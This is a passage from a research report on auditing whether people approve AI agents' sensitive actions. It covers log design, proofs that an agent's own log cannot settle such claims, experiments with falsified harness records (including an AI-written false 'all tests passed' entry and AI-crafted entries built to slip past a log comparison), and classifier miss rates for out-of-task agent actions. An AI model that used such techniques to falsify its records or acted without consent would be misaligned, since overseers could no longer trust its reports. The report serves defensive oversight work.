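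| The set-up gave nobody a chance to approve | Settings or code without an approval step | Policy not met |
| Somebody may have approved it, but no record survives | An outage or a gap in the approval system's log | Undetermined |

The AgentDojo runs belong in the second row, except that AgentDojo had no approval policy to break. Many real agents may belong there too. Yao, Yang and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source harnesses and found that 32 have no approval step for an ordinary MCP tool call by default. The 32 include all 16 toolkits that developers use to build their own agents. The study covers default settings, not deployments, and many operators may have switched approvals on.

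For a firm that relies on such a default, approvals are missing because the agent never asks managers for them, not because the managers are careless. Training the managers therefore wouldn't raise the approval rate. The reviewer can usually establish from the settings that the agent never asks, without reading any runs.

### The same chains under four definitions

STAC chains have several user messages, so approvals are possible. How many there are depends on the definition:

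| Definition of an approval | Chains | Share of 483 |
|---|---|---|
| A call to a tool whose name suggests approval | 6 | 1.2% |
| Approval keywords anywhere in the user's messages | 70 | 14.5% |
| Stricter wording that grants permission | 39 | 8.1% |
| Permission that comes before the harmful step | 3 | 0.6% |

The highest count is 23 times the lowest, although all the counts come from the same chains. Only the last definition counts approvals that could have prevented the harm. Even those three approvals aren't honest consent, because a model playing an attacker wrote the user's side of the conversation.

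The exact wording of an approval matters less once its position is fixed. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) told the simulated airline customers in τ-bench to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation. A gpt-4.1 agent then made changes without an explicit "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. Sikaroudi checked only the customer's latest message before each change, and accepting "go ahead" as a yes lowered the count only to 12. In nearly all the remaining cases, the customer had either told the agent to stop asking or sent something that confirmed nothing, such as a user ID.

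As Sikaroudi points out, a keyword search would also count "yes, but not that one" as an approval, and checking position doesn't prevent this. A button that approves one specific action avoids the problem.

The outcome of a run also doesn't show whether the customer approved the changes. In one set of runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and τ-bench gave 8 of them full marks because the final bookings were correct. When the customers were cooperative, the same model made every change directly after an explicit yes. A sample from a month of mostly cooperative customers may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent behaves with impatient ones.

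Counting breaches of other rules can also inflate the figure, so an approval rate should count only breaches of the approval rule. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used AI judges to check recorded customer service runs against the agents' own instructions. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation across that model's runs was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the airline's policy forbids but which has nothing to do with consent.

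### Three tests of a recorded approval

A reviewer should count an approval only if it came before the action, covered that action with those arguments, and was still valid when the action ran.

Checking whether an approval came before the action requires a time for both. If the payment left at 10:04 and the wholesaler's manager clicked "approve" at 10:05, the manager reviewed the payment but didn't authorise it. The times often come from two systems, so a gap of a second or two may only be a difference between their clocks.

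*Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, offers a strict standard for the arguments. A protected call can run only with an unused permit, issued earlier in the same task, for the same operation and exact arguments. Each permit covers at most one call, even if that call fails. By this standard, approval for a payment of €8,400 doesn't cover one of €8,900 or one to a different account, and a repeat payment after a dropped connection needs its own approval.

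For a standing permission, the reviewer has to check whether the call falls within its terms. Kekatos and colleagues ran a similar check on 25 ordinary banking runs. A rule against any unapproved transfer flagged 11 of them, while a rule covering only transfers to payees who did not appear in earlier account data flagged 6. For a firm that permits payments to known suppliers, the first rule would produce five false violations.

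Whether an approval is still valid depends on how much time has passed and what has changed since it was given. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own log because AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge record the order of events but no clock times. Consent in their log lasted 24 hours, so an export passed the check 12 hours after consent but was a violation after 48 hours. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes storing a start and end time with each approval, along with the session, the task and the policy version. A reviewer could then tell whether an old approval still applied.

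The tests can change a result considerably. In an invented example, the wholesaler's reviewers sample 100 large payments and find an approval in the same run for 94. Three of the approvals came after the payment, five name a different amount or payee, and two had expired. Four more don't record the amount, so those payments are undetermined. The other 80 approvals pass all three tests, so the sample's approval rate is between 80% and 84% rather than 94%.

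### Sorting tools by name

A reviewer also needs to know which calls required approval. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into risk classes by looking for words such as "delete", "transfer" or "share" in their names, and checked the result against hand-made labels for 54 tools. Precision, the share of assigned labels that were correct, was 0.90 (27 of 30). Recall, or sensitivity, was 0.84 (27 of 32). The method was weakest on tools that send data out, finding four of six.

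If the same accuracy applied to calls, a firm with 1,000 sensitive calls would find 840 of them and wrongly flag another 93. The total of 933 is close to 1,000 only because the 93 wrongly flagged calls partly offset the 160 missed ones. The actual error could be much larger or smaller, since one misclassified tool may account for thousands of calls.

Leaving sensitive tools off the list can badly distort the approval rate if the firm also uses that list to decide when to ask for approval. Suppose managers approve all 840 calls to listed tools, but another 160 sensitive calls go to tools missing from the list. Those 160 never trigger a prompt, so nobody approves them. The firm would report an approval rate of 100% when the true rate is 84%. To detect this, someone has to check calls to tools that aren't on the list.

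Small labelling errors had large effects in the replays as well. Replacing the keyword labels of the 54 tools with the hand-made ones raised the share of ordinary AgentDojo runs that the software flagged from 29.3% to 43.9%. An earlier version of the keyword list included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched the end of "slack", so the software treated 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals. Each one cleared all the later actions in its run. Kekatos and colleagues found and corrected this error, but a firm that never checks its keyword matches by hand could easily miss a similar one.

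Tools outside test collections seem harder to sort. Yao, Yang and colleagues found 319 destructive tools in 40 code repositories, but their automatic rule flagged only 54 (17%), even though it used descriptions and safety annotations as well as names. The rule failed to find 131 of the tools in the code, which is less of a problem for a firm that has a full list of its agent's tools. But it flagged only 29% of the 188 it did find.

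Tools often come with little information to sort them by. Of 1,856 MCP tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 had annotations, and about 65% had descriptions that stated only the basic function. A firm whose agents use a few dozen tools should label them by hand. Even careful readers will disagree about some of them. In the study by Yao, Yang and colleagues, two AI models that read the code agreed in 89% of cases on whether a tool was destructive, and human checkers thought some of the "destructive" actions, such as renaming a project, were reversible or harmless.

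### Twelve fields for each record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields to log for every event. They don't define each field in detail, so the middle column gives its likely meaning.

| Field | Likely content | Use in checking an approval |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Clock time of the event | Order and validity |
| `actor` | Person or software that acted | Whether a person approved |
| `tool` | Tool that the agent called | Whether the call was sensitive |
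| `action` | Type of action, such as "delete" | Whether the call was sensitive; match with the approval |
| `object` | File, account or record affected | Match with the approval |
| `recipient` | Person or account receiving something | Match with the approval |
| `source` | Where the information came from | Whether the payee came from a reliable record |
| `approval_id` | Reference to the approval | Link between call and approval |
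| `session_id` | Session the event belongs to | Limits of a permission for one session |
| `state_before` | State of the object before the action | What the approver was agreeing to change |
| `state_after` | State of the object afterwards | Whether the approved change happened |
| `trust_domain` | Whether the content came from a trusted system | Whether to rely on the record |

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge generally record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or the recipient. They lack clock times, approval and session identifiers, the two states and the trust domain. Some commercial products do better. For example, Claude Code's decision event identifies the call and the source of the decision.

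According to Kekatos and colleagues, the fields are easy to record because the harness has all of them when it calls a tool. That seems too optimistic for `state_after`, because the harness often can't detect the final effect of a call, as with the wholesaler's bank transfers.

The list also has no field for the amount of a payment, the expiry of an approval or the result of a control check, so the approval identifier needs to point to a fuller record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a record that contains the approver's identity, the prompt the approver saw and the time, ideally with a signature that ties them to the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the rule that matched the call and the permission's scope and validity period.

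More fields don't help if nobody has a chance to approve, because `approval_id` will always be empty. A log is easier to interpret if the harness also records whether the field is empty because a person refused, nobody answered, or the software never requested approval.

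## Proof and experiment: when an agent's own log can settle a claim

The checks on an approval's timing, scope and validity work only if the log is true and complete. The agent's harness usually writes that log, and the organisation that runs the harness usually wants the approval rate to look good. Administrators can lock the telemetry settings so that developers can't switch the log off. But Kovrr's *The Three Questions Every AI Telemetry Claim Should Survive* (2026) points out that locking them doesn't make the agent's account of its own behaviour independent of the agent.

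### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can obtain them
- the decision rule, which says what evidence leads to what verdict.

Before professional auditors agree to check a statement, they ask whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can obtain evidence. The list adapts these questions. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails whatever the log contains, because it names no policy, period or record. Fixing the four items in advance also stops an operator who finds an unapproved email from deciding that the policy never covered it.

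Zhao's worked case, constructed for teaching, concerns a firm whose agent summarises a folder of documents and emails some of them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". Rewritten as an auditable claim, this becomes:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment |
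| Actions and period | Every email in March 2026 in which the agent sent an attachment to someone outside the firm |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorisation server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below |

A grant is a permission that the authorisation server, which is separate software, issues and records. It identifies the attachment by its hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. The rewritten claim is weaker than the original sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover several documents for the same recipient.

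There are three possible verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the breach is a missing approval, the log that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

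Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Auditable Agents* that, for a single action, if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, no number of records can show whether the agent complied. For example, a log of 20,000 emails that omits recipients can't show that anyone approved the recipient of any of them. Zhao uses "undecidable" for such an action as well as for a whole claim. This report continues to call the action "undetermined" and uses "undecidable" only for the whole claim.

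### The email claim in five states

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on email tx-19 | This email met the policy |
| C | For email tx-23, a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant | This email broke the policy; March claim contradicted |
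| D | For email tx-31, no grant named in the agent's log, and the grant log for that hour lost | This email undetermined |
| E | Three emails in the agent's signed log, four at the gateway | The fourth email undetermined |

The configuration in State A shows what the agent could do in March. It contains no emails, so it can't show that the approval step ever ran.

In State B, the authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved the recipient and the attachment. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery a second later with a matching hash that it had computed itself. These records are good evidence about one email, but the March claim still needs the same match for every other delivery.

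In State C, the log records that the user confirmed the email, which many firms would count as an approval. But the agent's own interface wrote that entry, so it shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account. According to a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". P-7 requires a grant, and the complete grant log contains none for this email. This one email is enough to contradict the March claim, even if most of the other records are missing. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the user meant to approve the email, which no log can show.

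In State D, the firm lost an hour of the grant log when it moved its storage. The approval may have been in the lost part, so it would be wrong to report a violation. Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the email.

State E has the best-protected log. Its signature is valid and nobody appears to have edited the entries, but the gateway delivered one more email than the log contains. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The firm could settle this next time by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

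### Why the agent's own log can't support "every"

Zhao proves that this difficulty doesn't come from careless auditing. Call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The proof then compares two possible histories of March:

1. In the first history, the agent sends emails a and b, and a person has approved both. The claim is true.
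2. In the second, the agent also sends email c, which nobody approved, and leaves it out of its log. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log is identical in both histories.
4. A rule that reads only this log has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only sound verdict is "undecidable".

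The argument holds however carefully the auditor reads and however many entries the log contains. Three results follow from it.

The first concerns coverage. If an unapproved action could have happened without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, no sound rule can return "supported". An auditor who has only the operator's own log is always in this position. One remedy is to route every relevant action through a component that the agent's team doesn't control, such as the mail gateway.

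The result on authorisation applies the same reasoning to approvals. If only the agent's side recorded that a person approved an email, or if an independent log recorded the approval but not the recipient, the same records could exist even if nobody approved sending that email to that recipient. So the records again can't support the claim that someone did. By this standard, Claude Code's decision events, however detailed, can't by themselves support the claim that a person approved every command, because the harness writes them. A firm may still reasonably rely on them for its own management, but a customer who has to take the firm's word for the whole log has less reason to.

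The third result separates integrity (nobody changed the entries) from completeness (no entry is missing). In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. But if an action was never logged, the chain still verifies, just as it would if the action had never happened.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes the problem in a working open-source logger for agents. An operator who holds the whole hash chain can delete a day's entries, recompute the hashes and produce a log that still passes the check. An outside witness that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash would expose this deletion. It wouldn't expose a call that the harness never logged, because neither the count nor the hash included it. Zhao's proof covers such outside checkpoints as well as signatures.

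Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence. If the records show that an action happened and a complete grant log contains no approval for it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records.

These results depend on the assumptions that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them and that the agent's team can't alter those records. Another assumption is that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner, which is untrue wherever colleagues share a password. The last is that the agent's team may omit actions but never invents them.

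That last assumption is reasonable for a claim about "every" action, because nobody gains by inventing a violation, but it is less safe for a rate. If the wholesaler's log contained 100 invented payments, each with an invented approval, the approval rate would rise from 90% (450 of 500) to almost 92% (550 of 600). Zhao's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, because even a perfect gateway log can't support the claim if the agent can send email some other way.

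### What a sample can settle

Zhao leaves sampling aside, but the results carry over to it directly.

If reviewers find one unapproved external email in a sample, and the grant log is complete, then the claim "a person approves every external email" is false. Reviewers can find that email through a colleague's tip or a search for suspicious recipients just as well as through a random draw, because one real exception is enough to refute the claim.

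A clean sample can't support the claim, because the unread records could contain an exception. The large company's earlier limit of about 200 unapproved calls in 20,000 came from a clean random sample of 300, and it covers only calls that left a record. If the company's agents had made another 400 sensitive calls that left no record, nobody could detect them from the sample, and the number of unapproved calls could be as high as 600 out of 20,400, or 2.9%.

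A sample is better suited to testing a claim about a rate. When 540 of 600 randomly drawn calls had an approval, the 95% interval was 87.3% to 92.2%. This supports "at least 85% of recorded sensitive calls had approval" and contradicts "at least 95%", while "at least 90%" is undecidable. These verdicts have a small risk of error because they depend on which calls were drawn, so they are not sound in Zhao's strict sense, and the decision rule should state the confidence level in advance. The company needs evidence that the log covers all sensitive calls before it can drop the word "recorded" from the claim.

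### Experiments with false records

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether anyone can tell from an agent's record that the record is false. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the software writes itself and only adds to, and the other thirteen didn't have even that. An AI model judged the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor also found that no framework qualified. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and didn't cover gateways or approval systems that an operator might add.

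The researchers then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain and made it write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which said that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, as Zhao's third result predicts.

To test readers, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records of coding runs, removing, changing or adding one entry in each. AI models and people then judged the originals and the copies separately.

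| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 separated the two groups best but would be of limited use as a detector in an ordinary archive. If 100 of 10,000 records were false, it would flag about 49 of them along with 495 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

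The researchers refined the alterations until a model that saw the original and the copy side by side could not reliably tell which was altered, so cruder changes would be easier to notice. Newer models may also do better than those tested. But if an omission leaves the rest of the record consistent, even a perfect reader could not detect it from the record alone.

The models also overstated how well their answers were supported. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and say whether the answer rested on anything besides the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 said that 87% of its answers did, but a mechanical check of who wrote each passage found 69%. Gemini said 96%, and the check found 41%. A firm that uses an AI reviewer to check approvals should therefore use the log's format to determine who wrote each field, instead of asking the reviewer how well supported its answer is.

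### Comparison with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues' remedy was a second record, which they call a ledger. A separate process logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. An entry found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and an entry found only in the harness's record was false or altered.

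The main test used three harnesses running GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records as containing a false entry. In a later test with two more harnesses, it found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 clean records. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 140 clean records gives an upper limit of about 2% on the false-alarm rate. The real limit is somewhat higher because all the runs came from the same 14 tasks.

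The researchers had to adjust the comparison to reach zero false alarms. In an earlier test, with only the exceptions they had named beforehand, it flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of the flags were for harmless differences, such as the output of a run's last tool call, which the harness saves but never sends back to the model. Further exceptions reduced the number to one. A firm setting up a similar comparison will probably need time to learn the quirks of its own logs.

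The comparison also uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, dropped tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, though each record looked complete. Of the 412 tool calls that the model sent, 37 were missing. In most cases, the model had put several calls in one reply. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, so it rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

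At least 35 of the 37 calls were refused, so their absence would hardly affect an approval rate that counts only calls that ran, but it would matter to an investigator who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. The fault also depended on the model. By a slightly stricter count, the same version of SWE-agent produced 4 misleading records in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. Switching models can therefore reduce coverage even if the logging software stays the same.

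In another experiment, when a test failed, the harness told the model that it had passed and wrote the same false result in the record. The log of messages to and from the model couldn't expose this, because it contained the same false result. But the ledger also held each program's exit code, a number that the operating system reports when a program ends. Checking the exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failure, and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. For a payment agent, the bank statement serves the same purpose as the exit code.

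The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with every confirmation answered in advance, so no person approved anything. They show that a harness's record can look correct when it is wrong, but not how often approvals in company logs are false. A ledger like this one also can't confirm that a manager clicked a button in another system.

### Sampling in both directions

Financial auditors check whether the events recorded in a set of accounts happened and whether every event was recorded. Each check needs its own sample.

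| Start from | Look for | Possible reasons for a missing match |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | The transfer on the bank statement | The bank rejected the payment, or the log entry is false |
| The bank statement | The payment in the agent's log | The log dropped the call, the agent paid by another route, or a person used the same account |

Suppose the large company's log for last month lists 2,000 payments, and the bank statement shows 2,060 transfers from the agent's account. Reviewers draw 300 entries at random from each. Of the 300 log entries, 297 match a transfer on the statement, and the bank rejected the other three. Of the 300 transfers, 288 are in the log, so the log covers an estimated 96% of the transfers, with a 95% interval of 93.1% to 97.7%.

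No sample of the log could have found those 12 transfers. Comparing the totals wouldn't have revealed the size of the gap either, because they differ by only 60, while the samples suggest that the log is missing about 80 transfers and includes about 20 payments that never went through.

The unlogged transfers also affect the approval rate. Suppose the approval system holds a valid approval for 259 of the 288 logged transfers and for none of the 12 unlogged ones. If people sent those 12 from the shared account, the agent's approval rate in the sample is 259 out of 288, or 90%. If the agent sent them, it is 259 out of 300, or 86%. Until somebody establishes who sent them, the company should report a range of 86% to 90%, plus the sampling error. Reviewers who sampled only the log would have reported about 90% without knowing the figure was in doubt.

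A claim about control checks or refused requests has to start from the agent's log, because a refused payment never reaches the bank. A claim about money that left the company can start from bank records instead.

Matching is easiest when both records contain the same identifier, for instance if the agent writes its call number in the payment reference. Otherwise reviewers have to match by amount, payee and date. They should allow a few days at either end of the month, because a payment the agent sends on 31 March may appear on the statement in April.

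When two records are compared, each entry should match only once. Dai and colleagues asked an AI model that knew the comparison rules to add false entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the software checked only that the sentence existed in the ledger. Under a stricter rule that counted each ledger entry only once, the software caught every attempt in the second round. Payment checks have the same weakness. If an agent pays an invoice twice and logs it once, a comparison without the stricter rule will match both transfers to the one log entry.

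If both records are digital and share an identifier, software can compare every entry. Dai and colleagues' ledger and comparison took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. Reviewers can then focus on the mismatches and on a sample of approvals, judging whether each approval covered the action. Comparing only a sample of entries makes sense mainly when another company holds one of the records or people have to do the comparison by hand.

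### Cost, privacy and blind spots

Keeping a second record takes little computing. Dai and colleagues' ledger added about a millisecond to each model call. The information it needed took 1.08 times the space of the harness's records, though the version they ran used 2.78 times as much because it saved repeated copies of files that two harnesses kept rewriting. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gate that checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and each false alarm either interrupts the agent or takes up a person's time. Routing every sensitive action through one gateway and adding shared identifiers to old systems is probably the larger burden.

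Privacy is harder to solve with engineering. A full copy of an agent's traffic duplicates every invoice, email and customer record the agent reads, and gives more people access to them. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, and that organizations limit who can access it and how long it is stored. For P-7, those fields are the recipient, the sender, the time and the attachment's hash, but not the text of the email.

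Halo-record goes further and stores the arguments of tool calls only as hashes and redacted summaries. A hash can show that the attachment a manager approved is the one that was sent, but not that a payment was above €5,000, so the record also needs the amount or a note that it exceeded the threshold. An ordinary hash also offers little privacy for short values such as amounts, because anyone can hash every plausible amount and look for a match.

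How convincing a second record is depends on who controls it. A mail gateway run by the firm's IT department is independent of the agent and may satisfy the firm's management, but a customer might not accept it because the same company runs both systems. An operator can't quietly rewrite copies stored by the model provider. In their main test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

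Independent records also have gaps. In 2025 Microsoft reportedly fixed a fault that had let Microsoft 365 Copilot read and summarise files without creating an audit log entry (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*). People can also falsify records. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who changed the timing or content of records, or made them up. If a manager approves payments in bulk on Friday but enters Monday's date, comparing the agent's log with the approval system would not reveal that the approvals were backdated.

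Both records can still miss an action, such as a payment through a second bank account that nobody thought to include. Reviewers can look for such gaps by making one-cent test payments through every account and tool the agent can reach, then checking where each payment appears. If a test payment appears in neither record, sampling from either one would have missed real payments made the same way.

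## Surveys and usage data: what a recorded approval says about human attention

A firm can match every payment to a click in a separate approval system and still not know whether the manager read the request. Surveys of developers and usage data from Claude Code suggest that many people approve agents' requests without reading them closely. Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding, so it doesn't show how often finance managers do the same, but it does explain how a firm can have a recorded approval for every payment even if managers check very little.

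### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. They received 583 submissions and removed 122 for reasons such as duplicates and failed attention checks. They removed another 251 because respondents finished in under 13 minutes, and seven more after checking the answers by hand.

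Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review therefore does not reliably predict careful approval. One reason may be that developers can review code again later, while a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

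The 61% is the share of respondents who often quickly approved at least one of the seven types of action in the survey, not the share of approvals that were quick. For single types, the share of respondents ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Approving quickly can be reasonable when a request is familiar and low-risk.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

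These percentages don't describe developers in general, because the respondents volunteered and reported their own habits from memory. Even for a random sample, the 95% interval around the 61% would be about 51% to 70%. The time filter could also have made the sample look more careful than it should, because people who rush through a survey may also rush through approval prompts. But the filter removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results were in the same direction in both groups.

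Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than the 48% who said they read requests carefully, so a firm that surveys its own approvers will probably get answers that depend on the wording.

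Of the respondents, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A harness that turned ten quick approvals into a standing permission could therefore grant access the user did not intend to give.

### Automatic approval and interruptions in Claude Code

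Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which also contains the API sample, recorded what Claude Code users did rather than what they remembered doing. New users auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

The simplest reading of these figures is that people check less as they get used to the agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users, and they still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic interprets the same figures as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who approve each step have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step before it runs.

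Both could be true, and they can't be separated using these figures, because an uninterrupted turn is recorded the same way whether or not the user watched it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic adds that Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for each action, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to suit them.

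Watching an agent works well when its mistakes unfold slowly or are easy to undo. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But a payment can go out in under a second, so even a user who never looks away would see it only afterwards. Interruption can't replace approval for such calls. Watching also leaves no approval on record, so if the policy requires one, the call violates the policy however closely the user watched.

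### Auto mode and its error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action may run:

1. Harmless actions on a fixed list, such as reading files, go ahead without the classifier. So do edits inside the project folder and actions that the user's narrower rules allow.
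2. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the model blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

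In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a set of 10,000 from its own staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data thefts and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The 17% is about nine misses, so its 95% interval would be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the repository's history. Reviewers have to check human approvals for the same mistake.

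Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were accepting 97% of prompts by August. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting.

Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

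| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

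Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain part of that gap.

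People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one of its three groups, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants refused 59.6% of those. The participants had few prompts and plain descriptions, and a $25 lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command.

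But the other 96 out-of-task actions all ran with a person's approval on record, so an audit of them would have shown a 100% approval rate.

### What happens to an approval rate over time

Anthropic's 97% is an acceptance rate, the share of prompts that people accepted. The approval rate leaves out refused calls, so a firm whose managers refuse half of all requests can still have an approval rate of 100%.

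Switching to auto mode can immediately change the approval rate. In an invented example, a software team's agents ran 1,000 sensitive commands in July, each after an approval prompt, and another 1,000 in September under auto mode.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by a person | 1,000 | 20 |
| Approved by the classifier | 0 | 980 |
| Rate if the policy requires a person | 100% | 2% |
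| Rate if the policy also accepts software | 100% | 100% |

Under the first policy, the team has a serious compliance problem. Under the second, the rate doesn't show that people have almost stopped making the decisions. Neither rate shows whether the agents became more dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so the team may be better protected in September. The team should report human and software approvals separately and give the date of the switch.

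Standing permissions have the same effect more slowly. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each new rule removes calls from the count of human approvals, even though the company's policy hasn't changed.

Changes in the acceptance rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If rules take over the routine requests, the remaining prompts are riskier on average, and people may refuse more of them without having become more careful. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users paid less attention, that agents asked to do safer things, or that the mix of prompts changed.

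### Whether a person should approve every sensitive action

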